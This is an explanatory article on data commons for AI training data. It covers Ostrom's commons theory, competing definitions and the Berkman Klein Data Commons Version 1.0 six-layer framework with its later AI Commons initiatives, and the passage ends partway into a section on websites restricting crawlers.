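# Data commons for AI training data and the Berkman Klein Data Commons Version 1.0 framework

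## What is a data commons?

A data commons is a pool of data that many parties can use under shared rules. A community or a steward, which can be a person or an organization, looks after the data and applies the rules. The name comes from older commons, such as village pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, that groups of people have long shared and looked after. Biomedical researchers have run data commons since the 2010s. The idea also appeals to people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) because AI needs large amounts of data. In 2018 Elena Goldstein, Urs Gasser and Ryan Budish of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center proposed Data Commons Version 1.0, a six-layer framework for building data commons for AI in the public interest.

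The term "data commons" has no agreed definition. People who use it differ on how much say the community must have, and some of the confusion comes from the economics of shared resources, where the meaning of "commons" was already disputed.

### Training data and how developers obtain it

Training data is the collection of examples from which an AI system learns. For a program that looks for tumours, the examples might be scans on which radiologists have outlined each growth. For a language model, they are mostly text. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs fit the examples better, and the model is unlikely to learn what the examples lack. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the largest collections as drawing on the text and images of much of humanity.

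Much AI training data comes from scraping, in which automated programs copy the contents of web pages, usually without asking the writers or photographers. A developer can instead license material from a publisher or archive, which keeps its rights but permits use on stated terms, often for a fee. It can also buy a dataset outright, or pay people to write and label new examples. Other data is contributed, as when volunteers record sentences in their own language or patients let researchers use their scans.

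A data commons is one way to decide who may use a pool of data, and for what, when thousands of people may each have supplied a small part of it. The decision is simpler for scraped data, where the developer makes it, and for licensed or sold data, where the two parties to the contract do. The Living Library, a website of the research centre GovLab, also presents data commons as a way for AI companies to rely less on material they scrape from the internet without an open licence.

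### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as when somebody eats an apple. It is excludable if its provider can, at reasonable cost, keep people from using it, as a toll road's operator does with a barrier. Purtova and van Maanen (2022), in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, explain how these properties yield four kinds of good. Private goods, such as apples, are both rival and excludable, and public goods, such as national defence, are neither. Club goods, such as toll roads and golf clubs, are excludable but not rival, at least until they get crowded. Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, are rival but hard to keep people out of.

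The best-known account of what can go wrong with a common-pool resource is "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin. The essay was mainly about population growth, but it is famous for its illustration of a pasture open to all, where each herdsman decides whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from that animal, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, about −1. If there are ten herdsmen, the one who adds the animal bears a tenth of the damage and gains roughly 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so he adds it, even though the group as a whole gains nothing. Every herdsman has the same incentive, and still has it after each new animal, so the herds grow until they ruin the pasture. Hardin saw private ownership and government control as the two ways to prevent this.

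Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying cases that did not fit this story. Farmers in Nepal, for example, had shared irrigation systems without destroying them. Hess and Ostrom (2007) list several mistakes in Hardin's account. The first, and the most relevant here, is that he used the word "commons" for open access, a condition in which anyone may take from a resource and no rule limits use. He also assumed that the herdsmen hardly communicate and that each thinks only of his immediate gain.

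Hardin's conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) describes laboratory games in which players drew on a shared resource. Players who chose alone and anonymously overused it, much as Hardin would have expected. When the experimenters let them talk face to face between rounds, the group came close to its best possible harvest, although game theory predicts that talking should make no difference.

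Frischmann and colleagues also distinguish a commons from open access. Under open access, nobody owns the resource or has the right to keep anyone out, and the users are the public at large. In a commons, a group with defined membership holds the resource and can turn outsiders away or admit them on conditions. Ostrom studied groups that failed as well as groups that survived, and by comparing them she arrived at eight design principles that long-lasting commons tend to share. In her tradition, a commons is a resource together with the community that uses it and the rules by which that community manages it. Frischmann and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the management arrangement but not the resource itself.

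Rose (2020), in *Thinking about the Commons*, finds two meanings of "commons" in current writing: limited regimes of the kind Ostrom studied, and open access, which more recent advocates favour. Hess and Ostrom had already noticed that writers on digital information often used the word as a slogan for free speech and universal access. A website's "data commons" may therefore be a members' pool with a governing board or a set of files that anyone can download.

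### Why data fits the theory only partly

Data differs from a pasture, which is rival and hard to fence. According to Purtova and van Maanen, economists who write about data agree that it is non-rival and excludable, which makes it a club good. A hospital that lets another hospital copy its scans still has them. Data is excludable because it sits on a physical machine, and whoever controls the machine can shut others out by encryption or by law. In one of Purtova and van Maanen's examples, Facebook generally gives outsiders its users' data only through an interface for paying customers. Web pages that anyone can scrape are a weak exception, because their owners can put up barriers whenever they like. Economists long treated knowledge as the textbook public good because, unlike data, it is difficult to keep from people once it is out.

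Overgrazing is mostly not a concern for a data commons, because any number of developers can train on the same recordings without degrading them. Hess and Ostrom distinguished open access to information from open access to land, because the public benefits more as people share more good information. They saw other threats to shared knowledge, including pollution with poor material and enclosure, which closes off what used to be openly accessible.

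Supply is also a problem. Frischmann and colleagues note that ideas take time and money to produce, and that people may invest too little in them if everyone else can use the result for free. The same reasoning applies to a well-labelled dataset. But they warn against taking this reasoning too far, because much useful new work builds on older work that nobody paid for.

Data resembles a pasture in its upkeep. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, as Garrido-Merchán points out, but curating, documenting and hosting it are rival activities, since an hour a curator spends correcting labels in one collection cannot be spent on another. Users who take the data and leave this work to others are free-riding, and the pool can decay as a result, even though no records are used up.

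Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022), in *Data Commons Primer*, disagree with most economists and argue that data itself is subtractable, Ostrom's term for rival. They reason that when unwanted parties get hold of personal data, people lose trust and become wary of sharing any, even for purposes that would benefit them. This is plausible, but in their example people become less willing to supply new data, while existing data stays as usable as before. They also argue that it is hard to keep others from using data, because platforms must invest heavily in legal and technical gatekeeping to do so. But the platforms succeed, which seems to favour the economists' view.

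Part of the dispute involves two claims that Purtova separates in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*: that data is by nature a common-pool resource, and that people ought to hold data in common rather than leave it with a few technology companies. The second claim is political and does not depend on whether data is rivalrous. Purtova objects when people who make it apply Ostrom's design principles, which come from the study of common-pool resources, though she allows that the principles may carry over to a limited extent because groups have trouble cooperating in either case. Some critics argue that a commons is the wrong model for data altogether. But the definitions now in use mostly concern how people run a pool of data, and one can apply them without first deciding what kind of good data is.

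### Three definitions

*Data commons* (van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia, 2024) defines data commons as communities that "collectively and sustainably govern data and their relationships". Under this definition, the term refers more to the community than to the data it governs. "Sustainably" applies to both, so a database that outlived the group behind it would presumably count as a failure. The definition may also exclude projects that share data only for the sake of sharing.

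How much this definition requires depends on what counts as a community. Van Maanen and colleagues distinguish thin communities from thick ones. A thin community is a set of parties that share a practical problem. Their example is a proposed shared server from which separate businesses could each get the car data they need. The members of a thick community also share a language, moral beliefs and a long history, as do the Indigenous peoples who claim authority over data about themselves. The two types can overlap.

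*Ten Lessons for Data Sharing With a Data Commons* (Grossman, 2022) defines a data commons as a software platform that puts data, cloud computing and analysis tools in one place, with a governance structure that lets a community manage, analyse and share its data. Genome collections can reach petabytes (millions of gigabytes), more than most research groups can store and process, so researchers run their analysis where the data is stored. Grossman's main example is the US National Cancer Institute's Genomic Data Commons, which opened in 2016. It applies one data model and one set of processing steps to records from more than 60 cancer projects, so scientists can compare records that different teams collected in different ways.

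Grossman's definition includes governance, but he is less concerned than van Maanen and colleagues with who does the governing. On that point, he requires only that a partnership, non-profit or similar body hold the commons for the benefit of a community, and that nobody own it privately for commercial gain.

The GovLab's *Launch* (2025), which announced a guide to building data commons for AI, defines them most loosely, as collaboratively governed ecosystems for the responsible sharing of diverse datasets across sectors. The guide is for libraries, universities, governments and other data holders. "Ecosystem" is vague, but the guide partly explains "collaboratively governed" by telling organisers to design the main features with the people and bodies concerned and to record them in a formal agreement. A few months later, the GovLab's *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence*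 (2025) used the shorter phrase "collaboratively governed data ecosystems" and counted 60 examples from more than 20 countries.

A hypothetical case shows how the definitions differ. Suppose that a city's transport authority and three bus companies pool their passenger records, and that a joint board of the four admits researchers and AI developers who meet its conditions. This is clearly a data commons under the GovLab's definition. Under Grossman's, it is one only if the pool comes with computing and tools, and it may still not qualify if the companies own it for profit. For van Maanen and colleagues, the four organisations would be a thin community at best, and the passengers have no say. Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, have since reworded the definition so that the community governs "both the data it produces and itself". Under that wording, the passengers have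 at least as strong a claim to be the community as the bus companies do, because the records come from their journeys.

Google uses the name Data Commons for something different, a graph that joins public statistics from sources such as the US Census Bureau and the World Health Organization in a common format so that people can search them together.

### Open data, trusts, cooperatives and marketplaces

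Several other data-sharing arrangements compete or overlap with the data commons. The table compares their typical forms by who decides, who may use the data and who gains. Fia and van Maanen distrust such lists because officials can treat them as menus, picking an option without defending the political choice behind it. The differences in the "who decides" column are political choices of this kind.

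| Arrangement | Who decides | Who may use the data | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data commons | A community or steward, under shared rules | Whoever the rules admit, from members only to everyone | Users, and also contributors or the public if the rules provide for it |
| Open data | The publisher, at the moment of release | Anyone, for any purpose | Whoever has the skill and computing power to exploit it |
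| Data trust | Trustees | Whoever the trustees approve | The beneficiaries whom the trustees must serve |
| Data cooperative | The members | Members, and outsiders whom they admit | Mainly the members |
| Data marketplace | Each seller and buyer, deal by deal | Buyers | Sellers, buyers and the operator |

Open data is the easiest to confuse with a data commons. A publisher releases a dataset, usually under a standard licence, and anyone may then use and share it. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski think this suits public statistics, and they place open access on a scale that also includes various kinds of access by permission. They even list "open access commons" as one form, a label that Ostrom's followers would find hard to accept. Van Maanen and colleagues observe that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has promoted data commons as open data, expecting more exchange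 to create more economic value. Yet Tarkowski (2025), in a white paper for Open Future and the Open Source Initiative, presents the move from open data to data commons as a paradigm shift that open-source AI needs.

In a data trust, trustees control the pooled data and have a fiduciary duty to the people the data comes from, meaning a legal obligation to act in their interest. These beneficiaries may have no vote on who uses the data, but they are protected because they can hold the trustees to that duty.

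Members of a data cooperative own the organisation that curates and analyses their data. Garrido-Merchán compares it to a credit union, a bank owned by its depositors. Fia and van Maanen name Midata, SalusCoop and JoinData as working examples. However, a cooperative answers first to its members, and its structure does not oblige it to open its data to anyone else.

Van Maanen and colleagues contrast a marketplace with a commons by drawing on an old distinction between exchange-value, which is what someone will pay for a thing, and use-value, which is what the thing does for the people who need it. Buyers and sellers in a marketplace agree on a price and need never deal with each other again, whereas people in a commons keep dealing with each other because they are working on something they want to continue. An organization's legal form does not guarantee this continuing relationship, and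 Van Maanen and colleagues count some data cooperatives as closer to exchange, including those through which small and medium-sized firms share data from connected devices.

One project can fit more than one row of the table. Fia and van Maanen consider their definition of a data commons broad enough to include projects that call themselves trusts or cooperatives. A trust whose beneficiaries elect the trustees is similar to a cooperative, and a health cooperative whose members vote to let university researchers use their records would meet most definitions of a data commons.

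## What does the Berkman Klein Data Commons Version 1.0 framework propose?

The Version 1.0 framework divides a data commons into six layers, from the hardware that stores the data at the bottom to people's knowledge of the data and AI at the top. Goldstein, Gasser and Budish built it from conversations at a conference. It is more useful as a checklist than as an explanation of why some commons last and others fail.

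### The Geneva summit

The second AI for Good Global Summit took place in Geneva in May 2018. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations (UN) agency for information and communication technology, organises these summits with partners such as the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions. The aim is to find practical uses of AI that advance the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and protecting the environment.

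Participants in 2018 worked in four tracks: healthcare, satellite imagery, smart cities and trust in AI. According to ITU's *'Roadmap Zero' to AI and data commons*, a news report from the following week, a team of "Data Rapporteurs" followed the role of data in all four. Goldstein covered health, Budish trust in AI, Sean McGregor of the company Syntiant satellite imagery, and Marie-Ange Boyomo of ANIMA smart cities. Gasser, then executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, led the team.

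Gasser presented the framework on 17 May, the third day. In the session transcript, ITU's *Projects in Actions* (2018), he describes it as a snapshot of a still-emerging roadmap and as a "bottom-up" version 1.0. ITU preferred the name "Roadmap Zero". Goldstein, Gasser and Budish kept the version number 1.0 in *Data Commons Version 1.0*, which offers the framework as a roadmap for "data for good".

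The rapporteurs could record only what people brought up, and most people at a summit called AI for Good already want to share data for good causes. A company unwilling to share, or a researcher whose data commons had failed, might have led them to different layers. Biomedical researchers had been running data commons for years by then, but the examples in Gasser's session came almost entirely from the summit. Still, a problem that doctors, satellite engineers and city officials all raise is probably not specific to one field.

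Gasser and Budish made modest claims for the roadmap. Two months later, in a discussion paper for regulators titled *Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance*, Gasser, Budish and Ashar (2018) cited it among possible building blocks for governing AI. They did not think the existing proposals together formed a complete framework that anyone could apply.

### Storage, data and labels

Each layer covers a question that the organisers of a data commons would face. Gasser called the lower three layers a narrow version of the data commons, and all six make up the broad version.

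| Layer, from the bottom | Question it answers | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical infrastructure | Where does the data live? | Narrow and broad |
| 2. Data | What kinds of data are there, and where do they come from? | Narrow and broad |
| 3. Formats and labels | What does each item mean, and can other projects read it? | Narrow and broad |
| 4. Organisational practices | Why would organisations share data, and how do they work together? | Broad only |
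| 5. Institutions, law and policy | What do the rules allow, and do they help or hinder sharing? | Broad only |
| 6. Human knowledge and education | Do people understand the data and the AI well enough to take part? | Broad only |

For the bottom layer, Gasser mentioned the cloud, repositories on government servers, and decentralised systems such as blockchains, which are records stored across many computers with no single operator in control. He treated this as a technical choice, but it also affects who has power over the data. For example, a commons on a ministry's servers depends on the ministry's goodwill.

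In the second layer, the rapporteurs had begun to sort the data that came up in the tracks as quantitative or qualitative, and as structured (such as a table with fixed columns) or unstructured (such as free text or photographs). The sources varied even within one field. Goldstein's list for health included medical images, nurses' records, admission letters and social media.

The third layer is metadata, or information about data. Gasser gave the example of a satellite image with red dots on it. Anyone using the image has to know what the dots mark, such as water or snakebites, and whether they are in the right places. Projects also need compatible sets of labels, or one project's labels will be of little use to the next.

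Budish described a label for a whole dataset, which he compared to the nutrition label on food. It would tell developers who had not collected the data where it came from, how and when it was collected, and what its limitations are. People could read some of these labels, and software could read others. Budish hoped the labels would help prevent unsuitable uses, including those that accidentally introduce bias.

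Suppose a clinic shares skin photographs, nearly all of pale-skinned patients. A label that records this would warn a developer building a diagnostic tool for a country where most people have dark skin. But the developer could ignore the warning, and a label can list only the limitations that the collectors noticed. Food makers print nutrition labels largely because the law in many countries requires it. Budish did not propose a similar requirement for datasets, and without one, the people with the worst data have the least reason to describe it honestly.

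The idea has become more relevant since 2018. McGregor's satellite systems needed people to label individual examples. Language models learn mostly from text without such labels, but their developers still need to know where the text came from and what is missing from it.

### Organisations, law and people

The fourth layer concerns how organisations behave. Gasser wanted to know what would lead governments and private companies to share data and make the effort to put it into a form that others can use. He also emphasised communities of practice, meaning groups of people who do similar work and learn from one another.

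Boyomo gave the example of cities, which keep experimenting with digital services but have no common place to tell each other what went wrong. Participants in her track discussed building one, a "graveyard for experiments". They also discussed a sandbox, a simulated city where anyone could test an idea or simulate a tornado and see what happens. Both proposals depend on city officials being willing to admit their failures to outsiders, which software alone will not achieve.

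The fifth layer consists of laws, policies and institutions, which Gasser stressed can enable sharing as well as block it. Intellectual property rights can prevent data from being shared, but Creative Commons licences rely on the same rights to make sharing easier, by letting authors permit reuse in advance. The layer also includes privacy, data protection and the licences under which a commons releases its data. In a later paper for regulators, Gasser and colleagues wrote that a company takes a legal risk when it publishes a dataset containing personal information, so governments may have to offer some legal protection before companies will share.

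The top layer, which ITU calls the "human layer", covers education, public awareness, and the trust and common understanding that AI developers need to build with everyone else. Gasser added work with local communities, and named inclusion and diversity as values. Goldstein found the need for this layer especially clear in health, where officials, funders, doctors and patients all have a stake in the data. They may speak different languages, and even when they share one, a programmer and a nurse use different vocabularies.

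Goldstein also hoped that AI diagnostic tools could make medical decisions more transparent than they are now, since doctors cannot fully explain their decisions either. It is less clear how a data commons would do this. Perhaps doctors could compare a tool's advice with the cases it learned from, if those cases were in a searchable pool.

The narrow version would not be a commons under most current definitions, because it has storage, files and labels but no community and no rules about who may use the data. The broad version comes closer, but none of its six layers covers who may join, who votes or who settles disputes, which are central to Ostrom's design principles. A ministry could therefore complete all six layers and have a well-run government database rather than a commons.

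The framework also has no layer for funding. An audience member pointed out that data costs money to collect, clean, protect and store, and asked who would pay. One panellist acknowledged that this was a hard problem and suggested learning from the environmental and open-source software movements. The incentives in the framework's fourth layer come closest to an answer.

### What standards can do

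The framework's general aim is interoperability, the ability of data, systems and organisations to work together without special conversion each time. Gasser thought standards were the main way to achieve this in the lower three layers, and that the higher layers would need other means. He did not explain why.

The most likely explanation is that the lower layers mostly pose coordination problems. If one survey writes the day before the month and another does the reverse, neither team cares much which order they adopt, and both gain from agreeing, so a standard is enough. In the upper layers, people want different things. A phone company may lose a competitive advantage by sharing its records, and a patient may fear that an employer will see a diagnosis. A better file format addresses neither concern. The company may need payment or a contract, and the patient needs legal protection and some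 reason to trust it.

Agreement in the lower layers can still be difficult. An ITU director on the panel reported that his organisation already recognised more than 600 types of data. Some parties also profit from incompatibility. Gasser and colleagues use the example of mobile phone chargers, where a common standard makes it cheaper for customers to switch brands. This helps competition but may not benefit the maker they leave, and the standard came in only after the European Union mandated it. They also suggest a gentler method, in which a government adopts open standards for its own systems, as the United Kingdom's Cabinet Office did, and so encourages others to follow.

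People at the summit also disagreed about how much to standardise. Gasser spoke of an interoperable taxonomy, a scheme of categories that works across projects. ITU's *Projects in Action* (2018) records that in the afternoon session, Trent McConaghy of the data-sharing project Ocean Protocol argued that labels make a strict taxonomy unnecessary. Users would tag datasets as they liked, and a shared vocabulary would emerge. This is easier to start because nobody has to agree on terms beforehand. But if one project tags its fields "maize" and another "corn", someone still has to match the two labels.

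The best evidence for the upper layers came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who spoke in the same session about his work for the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty. The organisation invited machine learning researchers to Vienna in March 2009, and Russell's team essentially had a solution by late 2010, but the software did not go into operation until January 2018.

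Russell blamed the delay on contracts and politics. The university and the UN took two years to write their first contract and another two to write the second, which was identical. Some member states also turned out not to want better monitoring of the treaty. This is a single case told from Russell's side, but the team had nearly finished the technical part within two years and then waited seven more.

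Russell wanted the commons to offer fairly standardised agreements, so that each project would not have to negotiate from scratch. A template might well have saved the two years spent on the second contract, but it would not have won over the reluctant states. He thought each project also needed a "shepherd", someone experienced in getting such work finished, to deal with obstacles like that.

### Mapping crops

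McGregor used an example from the satellite track to show how the layers depend on one another. Satellites can photograph farmland worldwide, but software cannot learn to recognise the crops until people on the ground report what is growing in some of the fields, including which crops farmers grow together in the same field. With enough of these labelled reports, the system could produce crop reports for a region, a country or the world. McGregor suggested collecting the labelled reports by mobile phone, in a standard format and with the location attached, but said no standardised way to run such phone surveys existed yet.

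McGregor's example covers only the lower three layers, but one can fill in the details and extend it to the top layer. Suppose an agriculture ministry and three farmers' associations decide to build such a map.

They first need storage for large satellite images and an app that keeps a farmer's report until the phone finds a signal. At the second layer, they have to consider where the reports come from. If volunteers mostly visit fields near roads, the software will learn from roadside farms and may do badly elsewhere. At the third layer, every report needs coordinates, a date and a crop name from a common list. The date matters because a photograph taken in March can't show a crop that the farmer sowed in May. A nutrition label for the whole dataset would list the shortage of reports from remote fields.

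The associations must then give their members a reason to spend time on reports. An early warning of poor harvests or a small payment might be enough. The partners also need legal rules on who may see exact coordinates, because a field's location and crop together reveal a good deal about a family's income. The tax office would like to know this, and so would traders before they bargain. Finally, farmers have to understand where their reports go, and ministry staff have to understand that the map's estimates will sometimes be wrong.

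Problems in an upper layer can cause problems in a lower one. For example, a farmer who suspects that the tax office will read the report may leave out the most valuable crop. The label is then false, however good the format is, and the software still learns from it. The accuracy of the data in this example depends partly on the fifth and sixth layers, so organisers who leave those layers for later would probably have to collect much of the data again.

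### From a data commons to an AI commons

By the afternoon of 17 May, the summit's organisers had made the data commons one part of a larger plan. ITU's *Towards AI and Data Commons*, the slides for that afternoon's session, lists three other parts: people who build AI, "problem owners" such as cities or health workers, and a platform with computing services. Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, who chaired the session, called the whole plan an AI Commons.

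The argument for the larger plan was that too many projects stop after a successful pilot. Russell complained that they end in a publication or a talk and are then shelved, and that somebody else tries the same idea a year later. He pointed out that AI is only a small part of a working service. The rest is storage, computing and a way of getting results to people, and these are much the same for a weather forecast as for a forest monitor. If many projects shared them, each would pay less. Data owners would also find more customers, and so have more reason to supply data.

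Francesca Rossi of IBM gave another reason to prefer the wider name. She argued that AI also includes planning, search and reasoning, which do not depend on data in the way machine learning does. McConaghy described a decentralised network that would offer both free and priced data, which makes it partly a marketplace. He said people were already building it.

Computing, unlike data, is a rival resource, because an hour of processor time given to one developer is unavailable to others. An AI commons that offers computing therefore needs rules to ration it, much as Hardin's herdsmen needed rules for their pasture.

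The AI Commons later became an organisation. Its founding team included Banifatemi, Russell, Rossi and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to ITU's *Roundtable on Global Initiative On AI and Data Commons*. In February 2019, the group presented in Dubai on moving from shared data repositories to a full commons with computing, algorithms and talent, according to AI Commons' *Events*. ITU (2019) announced the AI Commons after that year's summit and listed more than 20 supporting organisations, which did not include the Berkman Klein Center.

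The group's history mainly credits XPRIZE and Ocean Protocol with the 2018 data commons proposal, with Berkman Klein "contributing the framework". The transcripts suggest two overlapping efforts, one by the rapporteurs in the morning and one by the technologists in the afternoon. Most of the later projects resemble the technologists' effort.

### What came of the plans

Each track at the 2018 summit proposed its own "Project Zero". The health track proposed a shared laboratory environment, and the satellite track proposed a global service platform on which a successful pilot could immediately become a worldwide service. The smart cities track proposed an "Internet of Cities", and the trust track proposed Trustfactory.ai, an incubator for new projects. ITU later credited the summit with 35 projects, including a focus group on AI for health that it ran with the World Health Organization. These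 projects came from the summit as a whole, and crediting the six layers with them would overstate their role.

In August 2019, XPRIZE, the Canadian research institute Mila and others proposed that ITU set up a focus group on AI and data commons. A roundtable with about 100 participants followed in Geneva in January 2020. By April, ITU's *Join the Global Initiative on 'AI and Data Commons'* invited anyone interested to take part. The initiative had one workstream for repositories of knowledge and expertise, another for connections to data marketplaces, and a third for scaling up existing projects. The satellite platform was still the first item in the third workstream, and it was still a goal. That workstream also included Technovation, a programme that teaches young women and families to use AI, and an XPRIZE effort to collect pandemic data.

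UN Global Pulse, an innovation initiative of the UN Secretary-General, led a parallel plan called the Global Data Access Framework with AI Commons, The Future Society (a think tank) and a programme of the consultancy McKinsey. Romanoff (2020) presented it in *Opportunities of Data Sharing and the Global Data Access Framework (Data Commons)* on the first day of the Geneva roundtable. By then, the partners had held three workshops, in the United Arab Emirates, Geneva and New York, with more than 100 organisations, received over 40 position papers and drafted a three-year plan.

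Romanoff described three pilot cases:

- In Dubai, a retailer's sales records and the health authority's patient data would help to predict where diabetes was likely to occur.
- In Uganda, data on people's movements would help the health ministry to prevent outbreaks of infectious disease instead of only responding to them.
- In Mexico, records from the bank BBVA would show how well communities recover from disasters.

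The slides for all three cases are labeled "preliminary" and "illustrative". Only the Ugandan case had an estimated time to impact, which was two years. The partners had not yet identified funding sources. Global Pulse had done related work, including an analysis of how population movements could predict the spread of disease in Uganda, but the framework was still being planned.

Romanoff also listed obstacles to sharing data at scale: too little evidence to justify investment, a mismatch between supply and demand, no shared vision, a lack of capacity to use the results, no common approach to privacy, and regulation that may have fallen behind the technology. All of these belong in the upper three layers of the Version 1.0 framework, and none is about storage or file formats. The list came from people trying to set up a commons with companies, and it gives some support to Gasser's decision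 to go beyond the narrow version.

ITU's initiative did lead to some working software through Project Resilience, which launched in October 2021 to build a public AI utility that would help communities prepare for environmental, health and economic threats. According to ITU's *Project Resilience*, the project's members demonstrated a tool for land-use decisions at the AI for Good summit in July 2023. Cognizant's *Project Resilience* lists that tool, which suggests land-use policies to reduce carbon emissions, and a demonstration of how different policies might have changed the course of COVID-19.

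Both tools help people choose policies, and neither is a pool of data. The project was designed to draw on data that third parties host. According to ITU's page, a separate working group "plans to develop" guidelines for contributing data, specifications for sharing it, and case studies, which would have been closer to a data commons. The parent initiative's home page, ITU's *Global Initiative on AI and Data Commons*, now describes the initiative in the past tense.

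The AI Commons group has returned to Berkman Klein, where it says it first presented a second version of its ideas in April 2025. In December it held a two-day kickoff in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which the center co-hosted. Participants included Creative Commons, the Wikimedia Foundation, the research group EleutherAI and Common Crawl, which archives web pages. The group now describes AI as an ecosystem that lacks a "coordination layer".

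AI Commons' current plans are again mostly about data. Its *Four operational surfaces. One common system* lists a pledge, a registry of where data comes from, a shared vocabulary called AMPL and a dataset. An institution would record its data in the registry and use AMPL to state what it expects from anyone who trains AI on that data. This is close to Budish's nutrition label, but adds obligations to the description.

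The pledge is a second attempt, following a Global Data Pledge that ITU's initiative launched in July 2020. An institution can promise to make its publicly accessible data available for AI training, to attach terms that return some of the value to the communities the data came from, or both. AI Commons' *Global Data Pledge* set a target of 20 institutions by 7 July 2026, in time for that year's summit. While preparing for the launch, the group listed the Internet Archive as having signed a founding attestation. It listed PleIAs, which maintains a large open collection of text, and EleutherAI as "in conversation", and a Harvard project with a collection of digitised books as "methodology aligned".

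## Why would pooling data help AI serve the public?

The institutions that AI Commons wants for its pledge need a reason to share their data, and advocates offer four. Cleaning data once takes less work than cleaning it many times. Small datasets can be combined into one large enough to learn from. A pool can also include people whom commercial data leaves out, and it gives developers outside the largest companies data to work with. Since 2023, many advocates have added that public-interest developers need another source because less of the web is open to them. The case for pooling is strongest for specialised data such as medical records, and the evidence of a shortage is weaker for general text. More data does not benefit the public by itself in either case.

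### Cleaning data once

Before software can learn from raw data, someone has to remove duplicates, correct errors, convert formats and record where each item came from. If ten developers start from the same raw records, they do much of this work ten times. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, lists less redundant data collection among the benefits of sharing, mainly for environmental reasons. According to the GovLab's *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI* (2025), much open data consists of tables, while AI often needs text, images or sound. A commons could put these kinds of data into a format everyone can use.

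How much work shared cleaning saves depends on how similar the developers' needs are. Suppose cleaning a dataset takes 100 working days, so ten developers working separately spend 1,000. With a commons, they spend 100 days on the shared cleaning, plus whatever time each needs to adapt the result. The total is 300 days if each developer needs 20 to adapt it, but if each needs 90, the total is 1,000 and the commons saves nothing. Cleaning can also remove something another team needs, such as street noise in recordings that would be useful for studying traffic. A mistake in the shared labels goes into ten products instead of one, although ten teams are also more likely to notice it.

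### Twenty hospitals

Numbers make the argument from size clearer. Suppose each of 20 hospitals has scans from 50 patients with a certain tumour, and a diagnostic tool catches 80% of such tumours. The hospitals don't know that figure. Each has to estimate it by running the tool on its own scans, and with only 50 patients, luck matters a good deal. The standard error (SE) measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate:

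SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of cases. For one hospital, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. For the 1,000 pooled cases, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true rate roughly 95% of the time. If one hospital estimated that the tool catches 80% of tumours, that range would run from 69% to 91%. With the same estimate from the pooled cases, it would run from 77.5% to 82.5%. Because n is under a square root, 20 times as many cases make the estimate only about 4.5 times as precise.

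This holds only if the cases are independent and the hospitals label them the same way. Scans from one hospital tend to involve the same scanner, staff and neighbourhood, so 50 of them usually hold less information than 50 scans from 50 hospitals. To account for this, statisticians multiply the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ measures how alike the results within a hospital are. A ρ of 0 means they are no more alike than results from different hospitals. Even a ρ of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 3.45 and raises the pooled standard error to about 2.3 points, so the 1,000 cases give the same precision as about 290 independent ones.

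Inconsistent labels are a bigger problem. Suppose half the hospitals count only clear tumours, of which the tool catches 90%, and the other half also count borderline growths, which lowers their rate to 70%. The pooled data would show a rate of about 80% with a small standard error, but that figure would be wrong for every hospital. Adding more hospitals would not help unless they first agreed on what counts as a tumour, which the third layer of the Version 1.0 framework covers.

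The formula applies to testing a tool. More examples also help when training one, though no equally simple formula predicts how much they help. The benefit is clearest with rare cases. If one tumour in 100 has an unusual shape, a hospital with 50 cases has about a 60% chance of having none with that shape, while the pool should have around ten.

### People and developers that commercial data leaves out

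Even a large collection can have large gaps. Tarkowski points out that the web does not represent the world's knowledge, languages and cultures, and that the gaps follow the divide between rich and poor countries. Companies may see little profit in filling gaps for languages whose speakers are few or poor. The GovLab hopes that data commons will make underserved populations visible to AI systems and so reduce bias. Its example is pooled voice recordings that developers already use for voice applications in under-represented languages.

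This argument assumes that somebody collects the missing data. Merging 20 collections that all lack the same people produces a bigger collection that also lacks them. If only 30 of the 1,000 pooled patients belong to a minority, the standard error for that group is about 7.3 points, which is worse than a single hospital's for all its patients. The organisers would have to find more patients from that minority, and some may not want to take part, since Tarkowski also warns that taking data from poorer countries can deepen existing inequities.

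Tarkowski calls it a paradox that data is both abundant, because most generative models draw on the whole open web, and scarce, because access to proprietary data gives a model a great advantage. This scarcity puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, since a company with a large licensing budget can train on newspaper archives that a university cannot afford. Shared data helps smaller developers build models. For example, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes an open language model from Swiss universities whose training data includes FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text. But the largest companies can use public collections too, so a commons may help everyone without narrowing the gap between large and small developers.

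### How much of the web has closed

Smaller developers depend heavily on web text that others have already collected. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) call the web the main "data commons" for AI, although in Ostrom's terms it was closer to open access. They measured how quickly websites were withdrawing from it, mainly by examining robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to fetch only certain parts of the site. Crawlers can ignore the request.

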